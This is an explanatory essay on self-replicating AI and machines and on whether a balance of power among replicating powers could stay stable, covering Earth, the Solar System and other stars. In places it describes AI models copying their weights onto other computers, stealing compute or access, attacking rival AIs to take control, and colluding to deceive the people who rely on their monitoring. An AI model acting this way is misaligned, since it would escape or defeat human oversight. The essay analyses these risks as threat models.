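# Self-Replicating AI Systems and the Balance of Power: Stability, Monitoring and Control on Earth and in Space

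## What self-replicating AI systems are, and what a stable balance among them would mean

A self-replicator is a system that can make working copies of itself, which can in turn make more. Bacteria are a familiar example. Artificial replicators can be digital or physical. A digital replicator is an AI system that can copy its software and weights (the large file of numbers, produced by training, that determines how the system behaves) to other computers and run there. A physical replicator is a machine or set of machines that can build more of itself from raw materials and energy, such as a robotic factory on the Moon that mainly builds more robotic factories. A physical replicator that travels to other star systems and copies itself there is called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

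Both kinds bear on the old political question of whether several independent powers can coexist without one coming to rule the rest. An ordinary army or industry grows about as fast as its owner can pay for it, but replicators can build more of themselves, so a small state, a company or an uncontrolled AI system might quickly go from almost nothing to a strength that took its neighbours decades to acquire. Whether those neighbours could stay independent depends a good deal on what a replicator needs to make a copy.

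### What it takes to make a copy

Von Neumann worked out the logic of machine self-reproduction in lectures in 1949 and a manuscript from 1952–53. He saw that a machine seems to need a complete plan of whatever it builds, but no machine can hold a complete plan of itself among its own parts. In his grid model, a machine that fills a rectangle of *n* squares needs a description at least 2*n* + 12 squares long, so the plan never fits inside. He therefore put the description on a tape attached to the outside. A constructor reads the tape and builds the machine it describes, and a copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A control unit runs the constructor and copier in turn, attaches the new tape to the new machine and separates them from the parent. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and control unit, the offspring has everything its parent had and can reproduce too. Without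 the copying step, the new machine would have no tape and could not reproduce. Von Neumann had the copier work from the tape because a tape stays still, whereas a working machine reacts to being probed and may change under inspection.

The tape can also describe an extra device, which each generation then builds along with the copy. A replicator can therefore produce mining equipment or weapons while it multiplies. Later generations all inherit a random change in the part of the tape that describes the extra device, but a change in the part that describes the copying machinery usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce.

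Von Neumann's account covers the logic of self-replication but leaves out most of the engineering. He assumed an unlimited supply of finished parts and set aside fuel and energy. The history *From Idea to Reality* adds that his machine cannot repair itself. Even the grid version was too large for the computers of his day. It first ran in the 1990s, when Pesavento's *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* described a working program whose tape has the same double use.

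For a digital replicator, the tape is the file of weights together with the software that runs it, and any computer can duplicate a file. The constructor is the data centres that other people have already built. The replicator still needs computers, money and access. A large model needs specialised chips with a lot of fast memory, which an ordinary laptop lacks. Somebody must pay for time on those chips, unless the replicator steals it. The replicator also needs access to its own weights, which many developers guard, and to the machine it will run on, through an account, a password or a security flaw. It can copy itself quickly, but its numbers are limited by the computers it can get, and their owners can switch them off if they learn what is running.

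A physical replicator has no such constructor available. It must find matter and energy and make every part of itself, including the parts that are hard for human industry to make. The engineer Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argues that asteroids can supply all the materials needed: metals, ceramics, volatile substances such as water, chemical reagents and the feedstock for plastics. He counts mining in near-weightlessness among the chief challenges. Motors and electronics are another obstacle. Ellery reports 3D-printed electric motors, which might eventually be made from extraterrestrial material, and a method for printing neural network circuits.

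A self-replicating system that must import even a few essential parts depends on their supplier. For example, a lunar factory that makes 99 percent of its own mass but imports its computer chips can multiply only as long as someone ships the chips, so the supplier can stop its growth.

### Three scales, and what exists at each

Replicators could operate on Earth's computers, across the Solar System, or among other stars. A signal crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, but takes minutes to hours to travel between planets and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Evidence about one scale is therefore a poor guide to another. For example, we can learn very little from a cloud company's ability to spot a stolen account within the hour about how quickly anyone could detect a factory that someone has started on a planet fifty light years away.

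So far, there are examples only at the first scale. AI models and rentable computers exist, and experimenters have had models copy themselves between machines in tests. That is still some way from a population that can sustain itself against opposition.

In the Solar System, self-replicating machines exist as designs and components. Ellery traces the engineering back to a 1980 NASA summer study, which outlined a self-replicating factory that would industrialise the Moon using lunar materials. He also mentions a modest later experiment that demonstrated some aspects of self-assembly with a lunar rover. He describes the technology as under development, so the word "imminent" in his title is a forecast.

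Proposals for self-replicating probes to other stars extrapolate from those designs. The first detailed concept, also from 1980, put a 450-tonne robotic factory on a fusion-powered starship fuelled from Jupiter's atmosphere. Aeon's *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not* lists self-replicating machines among the breakthroughs still to come. Claims about such probes rest on physics and argument, because none exists to test.

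### One power or many

A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can dictate to the rest. Its opposite is a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Bostrom, who introduced the term, writes in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that such an authority can prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

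A singleton need not be a world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, and he even allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere because following it is advantageous. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth. The definition also makes the distinction between a singleton and a group of rival powers less sharp than the debate often assumes. If a hundred sovereign powers agreed never to release a certain kind of replicator and could reliably punish any member that did, they would behave as a singleton would on that matter, though they might remain rivals on everything else.

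A balance of power is supposed to keep a multipolar world multipolar. No member is strong enough to overcome the others together, and when one grows threatening, the others combine against it. The members need not be equal or at peace. European states fought one another for centuries under what historians call a balance of power. A balance is stable if, after a shock such as a new weapon or the sudden growth of one member, the reactions of the others restore a situation in which nobody dominates. How long it must last to count as stable is a separate question, and people who disagree about stability often have quite different lengths of time in mind.

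There are arguments for both a singleton and a multipolar world. Bostrom points out that a singleton could end arms races and other failures of coordination, but that if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards many powers. In their example, each new superintelligent AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it shares those values. If a large population of AIs survives, roughly a tenth of them will share those values, which might give humanity enough allies to bargain with. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this judgment tentative, and their case for a multipolar world assumes a certain amount of stability, because humans could die in the crossfire if the surviving AIs fought endlessly.

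### Three meanings of "inherently unstable"

The claim that a world of many replicating powers is inherently unstable can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

One is that war or takeover is likely during the transition to advanced AI, while some powers have the new technology and others do not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of this. A leading AI attacks as soon as it can, and a second AI survives only if it finishes its defence first. The leader wins whenever

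attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the second AI started. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 20, and the second AI is 15 days behind. The defence is ready on day 35, five days too late, although defending is the quicker job. With a lag of 5 days it would have been ready on day 25, and both AIs would survive. The model allows a single round of action and no bargaining, so it describes a dangerous period at the start. It has nothing to say about how the survivors would get on over the following thousand years.

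A second claim, which concerns that longer period, is that no arrangement among many independent powers can last indefinitely. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, by a PhD student who writes under the name JordanStone (2025), argues for it from accumulating risk. If every actor has some small hazard rate, meaning a chance per unit of time of causing a catastrophe, then the chance that somebody causes one approaches certainty over time, and does so faster when there are more actors. The arithmetic is correct if the hazard rate stays above some fixed minimum, but not if the rate keeps falling fast enough. For example, a total risk of one percent in the first century that halves in every later century adds up to only about two percent over all of time. The claim therefore depends on whether a civilisation can keep making itself safer, and do so faster than it adds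 new actors. It also sets a very demanding standard, since a balance that held for ten thousand years would fail it.

The third claim is that weapons let one actor destroy all the others. JordanStone takes the example from the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, who imagined a single civilisation sending out one probe that copies itself and burns any planet showing signs of technology. In Stross's words, "it only has to happen once". States with nuclear arsenals have kept a balance for decades despite their destructive power, because a state that attacks can expect retaliation. The threat of retaliation does not stop an actor that is ready to die, and JordanStone thinks the most likely attacker would want to end suffering across the galaxy and so would not be deterred.

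Whether a probe could do this is much less certain than the slogan suggests. In 2025, JordanStone guessed that there was a 75 percent chance that self-replicating machines, once released, would end a galactic civilisation. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that civilisations could defend themselves against such probes. JordanStone (2026) now partly agrees, describing the probes in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* as potentially easy to defend against unless they first grow in uninhabited space.

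One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. For example, a violent transition might leave several well-defended powers that coexist for a very long time, while a calm one might produce a thousand independent colonies, any of which could ruin the rest. But the second claim depends partly on the third, because if no actor can do more than local damage, the whole arrangement may survive repeated catastrophes.

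### Three positions and five questions

One position is that widespread replication makes any balance fragile, because a single defector with a replicator is enough to break it. The balance lasts only while every member behaves or fails harmlessly.

The opposite view is that the incumbents (the powers that already hold resources and defences when a rogue replicator appears) can contain it. They start with far more than it has, and they share an interest in acting together before it catches up.

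People who hold the third position would restrict replication before it spreads. They argue that once many actors in many places can replicate, no one will be able to take that ability away, so the rules and the means of enforcing them must be in place before then.

The first and third are compatible, and JordanStone's 2025 essay combines them, arguing that effective governance may have to be in place before anyone settles another star system. The 2026 essay considers a version of the second, in which several civilisations jointly contain any that exceeds an agreed limit on resources. JordanStone doubts that this would hold among billions of civilisations with different values. It might hold among five, but the argument doesn't establish at what number between five and several billion it would stop working.

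The disagreement depends on five questions of fact. In each, "rogue replicator" means a self-replicator that no accountable actor controls, or one that its owner uses in breach of agreed limits.

1. How fast do replicators grow? What counts is the doubling time, the time a population takes to double, compared with the response time, which runs from the start of a rogue replicator to the arrival of something able to stop it.
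2. Can anyone find a rogue replicator while it is still small?
3. Can defenders stop one that they have found? This depends largely on the offence-defence balance, or how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit that a defender spends.
4. Do copies stay loyal to their makers? If they drift, a power that replicates may be manufacturing its own future rivals.
5. Can anyone enforce a limit on replication, and so prevent proliferation, the spread of the ability to more actors or more places?

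## The case that widespread replication makes any balance of power fragile

People who think a balance among many replicating powers is fragile give two arguments. Some argue that small risks add up across many independent powers. Others draw on the theory of war, in which even a cautious power has a reason to attack a rival that is about to outgrow it.

### A single hostile probe

JordanStone sorts dangers by how far they can spread. An asteroid impact or a nuclear war can ruin one planet, so a civilisation with several planets would survive it. A supernova might harm neighbouring star systems but would leave most of a galaxy untouched. JordanStone calls the few dangers that could end a civilisation of any size galactic x-risks (existential risks). Several of these keep spreading once they have started, including self-replicating machines, the first on the list. A laser that can burn a planet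 in another star system is a local danger, but it could threaten everyone if it could also travel and build more lasers.

In a passage quoted in Hanson's *Beware general visible prey* (2015), Stross imagined a single hostile probe that would leave "a galaxy sterile of interplanetary civilizations" for as long as enough bright stars remain to power the probes' weapons. Each weapon is a Nicoll-Dyson (N-D) laser, which would draw its energy from an entire star. Wash Park Prophet's *The Great Filter* (2015) dismissed such machinery as far over the top, and nobody has built any.

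Replication reduces the resources needed for a large attack. Attacking a billion worlds with ordinary weapons would take an enormous arsenal, but a power with a replicator needs only one working copy, which finds the materials to reproduce along the way. A minor power could therefore do as much harm as a great one.

On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that the galaxy would stay in the state Stross describes. Some of the probes would eventually stop waiting and start growing rapidly inside a region they controlled, and once they had grown enough, the others could hardly stop them. The galaxy would then belong to whichever replicators grew first. Hanson's objection is to Stross's permanently empty galaxy, but it also suggests that a balance of power among replicators would not last.

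Others raised this worry before Stross. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman argued that self-reproducing probes are too much like viruses for anyone to build, because they would endanger their makers and any species they met. Sagan and Newman were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who took the absence of such probes as evidence that no other civilisations exist. Their argument gives a prudent civilisation a reason not to build the probes, but a reckless civilisation, or one that wants to cause such harm, might still build them.

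Other actors may be unable to defend themselves against self-replicating probes. In 2025, JordanStone argued that destroying things has always been easier than building or protecting them. For example, countries took thousands of years to create, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. JordanStone expected this gap to persist at the limits of technology, and could not conceive of a defence against a probe that observes its opponents' defences and redesigns itself to beat them. This argument extrapolates from very few cases, and it allows the probe to redesign itself without allowing the defenders to do the same.

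JordanStone's essay presents its estimates as guesses. It gives self-replicating machines a 100 percent chance of being possible and a 75 percent chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation. None of the ten dangers it lists scores 100 percent on both counts, but JordanStone considered it extremely likely that at least one of them is both possible and able to end a galactic civilisation. In a later comment, JordanStone explained that "probably" in the title, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, meant just over 50 percent.

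The blogger Bentham's Bulldog later restated the argument as the "Vulnerable Universe hypothesis". The name recalls Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future technology may ruin civilisation unless people govern themselves far more tightly. JordanStone adopted the name in 2026 and gave a more hesitant estimate, now putting the chance that galactic x-risks are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day".

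### How small chances add up

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on JordanStone's essay, argued that when an event in one star system can bring down all the others, settling more systems "creates more and more opportunities" for it to happen. A civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would face as much of this risk each century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. Ord agreed with the usual view that spreading out makes a species safer from dangers such as asteroids, which strike one place at a time. *Space settlement and the time of perils* supports that view by arguing that our species, like others, seems more likely to survive if it is widely distributed.

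The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance that one system starts such a catastrophe in a given century, so that the chance it doesn't is 1 − *p*. If *N* systems act independently, the chance that none of them starts one in that century is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. Over *t* centuries there are *N* × *t* such chances, and all of them have to turn out well. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

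1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

When *p* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*pNt*), where e is about 2.718. The total hazard, *pN*, is the expected number of catastrophes per century.

Suppose *p* is one in a million, which would be an impressive safety record. JordanStone's essay mentions potentially hundreds of thousands of independent actors, so take 100,000 systems. The total hazard is then 0.1 per century. The chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5 percent in the first century, and the civilisation has even odds of lasting about seven centuries. The same value of *p* gives very different results for other numbers of systems:

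| Independent systems | Chance of a catastrophe within a century | Time until survival is an even bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 69 million years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 69,000 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 690 years |
| 1 million | 63% | 69 years |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 8 months |

These are the times until somebody starts a catastrophe, not until it reaches everyone. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so even a probe moving at nearly the speed of light would need about 100,000 years to cross it. Distant star systems might survive long after the first disaster.

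Ord calculated that keeping the total risk near one percent per century across 100 billion systems would require each system to hold its own risk to about one in ten trillion. He thought that getting a single world's risk down to one percent within a few centuries might not be very hard, but he was much less sure that anyone could reach one in ten trillion.

He also gave a simple model in which spreading to more planets first lowers a civilisation's risk of destruction and then raises it. Each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet, and the survivors can resettle any planet that fails alone. With one planet, the risk is about 10 percent per century. With two, both must fail in the same century, so the risk drops to about 1 percent. At six planets, the chance that all fail separately is only one in a million,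 but the chance that one of them destroys the rest has risen to six in a million. Beyond that, additional planets add more danger than protection, and at a million planets the risk is about 63 percent per century.

Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, so the best number of planets could be very different from six. But in any model of this kind, the protection that each additional planet adds shrinks quickly, while the danger it adds stays the same.

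### What the arithmetic depends on

The formula makes eventual ruin nearly certain, but only if *p* and *N* stay fixed, the systems act independently, and any of them can destroy all the others. Changing any of these assumptions can completely change the result.

If the total hazard starts at 0.1 per century, as in the example with 100,000 systems, and halves every century after that, it adds up to 0.2 over all of time. The chance of surviving forever is then e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. A slower decline may not be enough. If the hazard is 0.1 in the first century, 0.1/2 in the second, 0.1/3 in the third and so on, it falls forever, but its sum grows without limit. The civilisation then has a 47 percent chance of lasting a thousand centuries, about a 24 percent chance of lasting a million, and zero chance of lasting forever.

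The total hazard across all systems has to fall. If the number of systems doubles each century, the risk per system must fall by three quarters each century for the total to halve. The number of systems can't keep doubling at that pace forever. No settled region can grow faster than light, so the number eventually grows no faster than the cube of time. If the risk per system halved every century, the total hazard would eventually fall, although it might be very high in the meantime. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could keep halving that risk for even ten centuries, which would reduce it about a thousandfold. Ord thinks lasting survival might require humanity to make safety a permanent priority.

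It matters just as much whether the systems' risks are independent. Suppose all 100,000 systems run on the same AI design, which has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, each system has a one-in-100,000 chance per century of starting a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the chance is zero. An observer who doesn't know whether the flaw exists would still put each system's risk in the first century at one in a million, as before. But the chance of a catastrophe in that century is now about 6.3 percent instead of 9.5, and over all of time it never exceeds 10 percent, because adding systems or centuries creates no risk if the design has no flaw.

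In the 2026 essay, JordanStone calls a lack of divergence one of the strongest arguments against this worry. Advanced civilisations might converge on the same moral views, or at least agree that nobody should risk destroying everyone. Alternatively, one founder might send the same AI system to every star. JordanStone notes that the chance of a catastrophe would then be close to either zero or one, because all the systems would do roughly the same thing. Similarity therefore protects a civilisation only if the values or AI systems its members share are safe.

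Independence also matters when counting *N*, which should be the number of places that decide separately how careful to be. Ord doubts that doubling a system's population doubles its risk, because a well-governed system can be more careful than its most irresponsible citizen. A thousand colonies that enforce common rules might therefore count as one, and a single planet with fifty rival governments might count as fifty.

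The argument also assumes that one actor can destroy all the others. If catastrophes stay local, having many star systems is a great advantage. If each of 100,000 systems had a 10 percent chance of ruining itself per century, about 10,000 would fall in an average century, and the other 90,000 could resettle them. The chance of losing all of them at once would be negligible. Such a civilisation would suffer terribly, but the balance of power might well survive.

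JordanStone's own guess leaves room for this. The 75 percent figure is an estimate of whether self-replicating machines are capable of ending a galactic civilisation at all, so the other 25 percent is the chance that they can't, however many times they are released. If each release had a separate 75 percent chance of success, a civilisation would have to survive every one. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on JordanStone's essay, pointed out that Stross's probe kills civilisations before they have advanced technology, whereas an advanced civilisation could probably watch for the weapons that replicators build and destroy them early. JordanStone claimed in the essay in 2025 that offence always wins in the end, but by 2026 expected fundamental physics to favour the defence.

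Ord's version of the argument covers only dangers that nobody can defend against. His examples include vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light, but not hostile probes. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on vacuum collapse in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. *Destroying the universe* argues that if someone could trigger it deliberately, any sufficiently advanced civilisation could destroy most of the future's value on its own. The argument from accumulating chances is strongest for dangers like this, and for self-replicators it is only as strong as the claim that defenders cannot stop them.

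### Why a declining power may strike first

A balance can also fail much sooner, without a weapon that destroys everyone. Suppose the stronger of two powers expects its rival to overtake it. The rival can offer generous terms now in return for peace, but both sides know it can demand better terms for itself once it is stronger. Political scientists, notably James Fearon and Robert Powell, call this a commitment problem. There is a deal that both sides would prefer to war, but the rising power cannot bind itself to keep it.

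For example, suppose two powers divide something worth 1 in each of six periods, so that 6 is at stake in all. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining power has a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 0.3 chance in any later one. If it attacks at once, it can expect

0.7 × 6 − 0.1 = 4.1.

If the declining power waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period, which is all that period is worth. From the second period on, the rising power could expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.1 = 3.4 from a war, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 5 − 3.4 = 1.6 for the declining power. Peace is worth at most 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 to the declining power, so it attacks.

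The rising power expects 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 = 1.7 from the war, so the two sides together expect 5.8 out of a possible 6. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 4.2 and 1.8. But the declining power can receive at most 1 of its 4.2 in the first period, so the rising power would have to hand over the other 3.2 later and keep only 1.8, when it could get 3.4 by fighting then. War can therefore follow even if neither side is malicious or mistaken.

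Whether a deal is possible can depend on the speed of the change. Suppose the same fall from 0.7 to 0.3 happens in four equal steps, one after each of the first four periods. In the second period the rising power has a 0.4 chance of winning and could expect 0.4 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.9 from a war. That leaves up to 3.1 for the declining power. Together with the 1 from the first period, this makes 4.1, the same as it could expect from attacking, so a deal is just possible.

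A higher cost of war can also make peace possible. In the original example, with the sudden fall, this happens once war costs each side at least 0.85, about a seventh of everything at stake, instead of 0.1. This may be one reason shifts in power so often pass without an attack. For example, only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

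Replicators can make the problem worse by causing a large, rapid shift in power. They also make promises of restraint less useful. A state that scraps its warships needs years to rebuild them, and its neighbours can see the shipyards at work. But a power that dismantles a million self-replicating factories and secretly keeps one can use it to rebuild the rest. The usual concessions, such as giving up weapons or territory, may therefore not reassure anyone.

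### What secrecy adds

In the example, both sides know the shift is coming. Now suppose the stronger power doesn't know whether its rival is replicating in secret. If the rival is, the stronger power's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 as before, and peace is worth at most 2.6 to it. If the rival isn't, the chance stays at 0.7. The rival would then accept the 1.7 it could expect from a war, and peace is worth up to 4.3 to the stronger power. An immediate war is still worth 4.1.

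Let *h* be the probability that the rival is replicating in secret. The best possible peace is then worth

2.6*h* + 4.3(1 − *h*) = 4.3 − 1.7*h*,

which is less than 4.1 as soon as *h* exceeds about 0.12. In other words, the stronger power does better by attacking if it thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that its rival is hiding a replicator, even though the rival is probably innocent.

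A rival that is not secretly building replicators will find it hard to prove, because it would have to show that no hidden factory exists anywhere. Opening every site to inspectors would also show a possible attacker where to aim. A rival that is secretly building them does best to hide them until it is too strong to attack, so the absence of visible growth is only weak evidence of restraint. The number of pairs of powers that could face this problem also rises quickly, from 10 among five powers to 1,225 among fifty.

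The example assumes that the declining power can attack before the shift is complete. That is often realistic on Earth and may be between planets. But if the two powers are at stars ten light years apart, the declining power sees its rival as it was ten years ago, and its attack takes at least another ten years to arrive. By then, a fast-growing rival may be far stronger than it appeared when the attack was launched. Distance therefore weakens the case for attacking a rival whose growth is already visible, though it may strengthen the case for attacking before any growth is visible, if the attacker can wait decades for the result.

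The philosopher Phil Torres has made a broader case that space colonies would fight. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres draws on international relations theory and the study of war to argue that a catastrophic conflict in space is likely enough to justify extreme caution, and that every delay in colonising space is therefore desirable. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* traces the inspiration to *Dark Skies*, a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed. Thomas Hobbes thought that people with no common ruler would live in constant fear of one another.

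Ord considers the argument that risks multiply across systems more robust than any argument about space wars. That is fair for accidents, because the formula doesn't depend on a theory of what distant colonies will want. But it applies only if some danger can destroy everyone, whereas a commitment problem can start a war between two powers armed with ordinary weapons.

### Powers that live off one another

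Hanson worries more about plunder. In nature, predators rarely eat all their prey, because the last few are the hardest to find. In the standard equations, the catch is proportional to the number of predators times the number of prey, so when half the prey are gone, the same predators catch half as many. If the prey could not hide, the predators would go on catching as many as before until none were left, and then starve.

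Hanson fears that a settled Solar System could come to resemble this. Better sensors would let each power detect almost any large activity, and better engines would let it reach the site. Everyone would use similar resources, so anyone's stockpile would be worth taking. Hanson thinks predators could map and track even the roughly hundred billion comets far from the Sun, which might otherwise serve as hiding places. Powers that prefer to build for the long term would have to join in, much as a country with an enemy on its border may have to turn its farmers into soldiers at harvest time.

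This scenario comes without an estimate of its likelihood, and it depends on raiding using few resources compared with what it brings in. Secrecy is the usual worry, because hidden replicators give powers a reason to attack on suspicion. But if everything is visible and poorly defended, powers may attack because they know exactly what they can take.

Accumulating risk could itself become a motive for war. In a reply to a commenter, JordanStone saw a good argument for expecting spacefaring civilisations to eliminate one another systematically. A power that accepts the formula will see each independent neighbour as a permanent addition to its own risk, however friendly that neighbour is today. Removing one of 100,000 neighbours that each carry a one-in-a-million risk per century would barely reduce the total, so it is hardly worth a war. The temptation is much greater when there are only two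 or three neighbours and each carries a risk of several percent. The motive is therefore strongest when powers are few and their technology is still unsafe, as may be the case soon after replicators first appear.

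## The case that many replicating powers can keep each other in check

Replicating powers could help stop a catastrophe as well as start one. People who expect a balance among them to last make four main arguments. First, newcomers start far behind. Second, the established powers all lose if a rogue replicator grows. Third, many watchers are harder to fool or disable than one. Fourth, the threat of sabotage can discourage a power from seeking dominance.

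### A newcomer starts far behind

In a settled region, somebody already owns the matter and energy that a physical replicator needs. Suppose a rogue replicator starts work on an asteroid in a Solar System full of industry. The owner may notice the missing material, and other people's telescopes can detect the heat it gives off. If it begins with a thousandth of its neighbours' capacity, it needs ten doublings to catch up even if they build nothing in the meantime, and they will probably build a great deal because they have replicators too.

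The newcomer may also be unable to make up for its small size with a better weapon. A commenter on JordanStone's 2025 essay argued that technologically mature civilisations would know roughly the same physics and could build the same machines, so an outsider would have an advantage only in territory it already held. The commenter added that a civilisation with backups in many places could restore whatever a local attack destroyed, if it had enough matter left.

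JordanStone's 2026 concession that defence may be easy does not cover uninhabited space. This is a large exception because an empty star system has no incumbents. A replicator that gets there first can use the whole system, and its neighbours may not notice it until it is as strong as they are. Being first can also favour the wrong side, as in Stross's scenario.

The frontier becomes a smaller share of the settled region as settlement spreads. Suppose the region is a sphere and its outermost ten light years are too new to defend. At a radius of 50 light years, this shell is about half the volume. At 500 light years it is only 6 percent, so most powers have well-defended neighbours on every side. But the surface is also a hundred times larger, so a rogue replicator has many more places to escape.

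### Whether superintelligence comes before settlement

The same commenter responded to the problem of the frontier by arguing that humanity would almost certainly create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, long before it had an interstellar civilisation. The superintelligence would have plenty of time to perfect its technology and take control of everything in the colonised regions. Settlement would then spread only under its supervision, and nobody there could build a weapon that threatened the rest.

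JordanStone agreed with the commenter about the order of events but thought the danger begins at a different moment, when an interstellar civilisation becomes inevitable. That may be as early as the first mission able to spread from star to star. An AI that greatly speeds up technology would probably arrive before a superintelligence, and someone could use it to launch such a mission in the interval. A later, faster ship could probably catch up, but the settlers might refuse to let an AI govern them and might be able to defend their new system. JordanStone would therefore avoid interstellar travel until someone has solved these problems, but called this a personal preference rather than a strong opinion.

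The essay cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus for the first interstellar mission to carry people. In 2025, the median date was 2248, with a 25 percent chance of a mission by 2116. Those dates leave a lot of time for superintelligence to come first, but a self-replicating probe could leave much earlier.

Even if the commenter is right about the timing, the answer undermines much of the case it was meant to defend. A superintelligence that controls all physical activity in every colony is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, or very close to one. The colonies might live as they liked in other respects, but they would no longer keep each other in check.

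### Why a coalition should be cheap, and why it may not form

Suppose ten powers would each lose 100 units of resources if a rogue replicator grew unchecked, and stopping it now would take 50 units in total. If they split this evenly, each would give up 5 units to avoid losing 100. Even a power that supplied all 50 units itself would come out ahead. The members of such a coalition can disagree about everything else as long as they all want to survive.

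An attacker that wants sole control is also less likely to succeed when it has many opponents. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, it must divide its resources among all of them and beat each one before that opponent's defences are ready. If it has a 90 percent chance of beating each of ten opponents, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating them all is about 35 percent. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, because a rival may already be preparing to attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a leading AI to attack anyway unless there is a substantial penalty for failure. A coalition can impose one, for example by refusing to trade with a failed attacker.

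However, each power would rather another took the loss of 50, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the powers can't consult each other in time. A power that acts loses 50 for certain, and one that waits loses 100 if nobody else acts, so the two choices are equally good when there is a 50 percent chance that all the others hold back. With two powers, each therefore acts half the time, and the chance that nobody stops the replicator is 25 percent. With ten, each acts only about 7 percent of the time, and that chance rises to 46 percent.

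Delay is especially harmful when the threat multiplies. If the cost of stopping the replicator starts at 50 and doubles whenever its numbers do, it reaches 100 after one doubling. That equals what each of the ten powers stands to lose, so none gains by acting alone. After five doublings the cost is 1,600, more than the 1,000 that all ten stand to lose together.

They could avoid this by agreeing on a rule beforehand, such as that the nearest power acts and the others repay it. Such a rule is feasible on Earth and probably across the Solar System, but it gets harder with distance. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines an aggressor that conquers an inhabited galaxy. Neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Promises to repay are no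 easier to enforce. In another of its examples, someone makes a bargain with a partner in the Andromeda galaxy and keeps his side for two million years before he hears that the partner has been cheating. The delay is much shorter between neighbouring stars, where news takes years or decades to arrive, but a replicator may double many times in a decade.

If defence is easy enough, each power can protect itself and ignore the rogue. Forethought accepts that star systems might then govern themselves in peace, but lists harms that good defences would not prevent. A rogue civilisation might trigger vacuum collapse, create enormous suffering within its own territory, or start a wasteful race for unclaimed resources. A coalition that only defends its members would have to tolerate the suffering and the race.

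### Many watchers instead of one

A single authority with enough power to stop every rogue replicator would have no free-rider problem. But *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, argues that such an authority would be a single point of failure, so an accident there could be catastrophic. Outsiders would also have strong reasons to attack or blackmail it, and ruthless insiders would compete to control it.

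A central authority may also be worse at noticing that its own AI is deceiving it. The post argues that one organisation would spend less on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) than many rival developers and users combined. It notes that the public often found problems in released AI models that internal and hired testers had missed. Rivals also have a motive to look for faults that the owner would prefer to overlook.

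The post uses seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps a computer's components apart, to show that a strong system can have weak parts. Each component can reach only what it needs for its task, so an intruder who breaks into one gains little. In a challenge run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, vehicles and aircraft running seL4 withstood determined attackers. But seL4's engineers proved mathematically that it keeps components isolated, while rival powers share one physical world with no engineered barriers between them.

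*Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that a world with many powerful AIs would face a constant risk of attempted takeovers and that many more people could get hold of biological and cyber weapons. It claims only that such a world might be the lesser evil and deserves more attention.

The AIs watching one another might also collude. The post suggests that AIs able to read each other's code could keep agreements that people can't, because each could check in advance how the other would behave. They could use the same ability to keep a secret agreement against the people who rely on their monitoring.

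A large conspiracy does run the risk that one member exposes it. In the earlier example, where each AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a group of twenty picked at random has an 88 percent chance of including at least one that does. That figure holds only if the AIs' values vary independently, which is not the case for copies of one system. Conspirators that can read each other's code could also exclude any AI likely to expose them.

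More varied AI designs would help prevent collusion, but they would also make it more likely that at least one design is flawed. Forethought discusses this tradeoff in connection with its proposal to put an AI guard on every colony ship. Identical guards might all have the same bug. Suppose each design has an independent one percent chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a one percent chance that every guard fails. With ten, the chance that they all fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one design fails is almost 10 percent. Ten designs are safer if the other guards can contain the failure, but one design is safer if a single unguarded colony can destroy everyone.

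### Deterrence by sabotage

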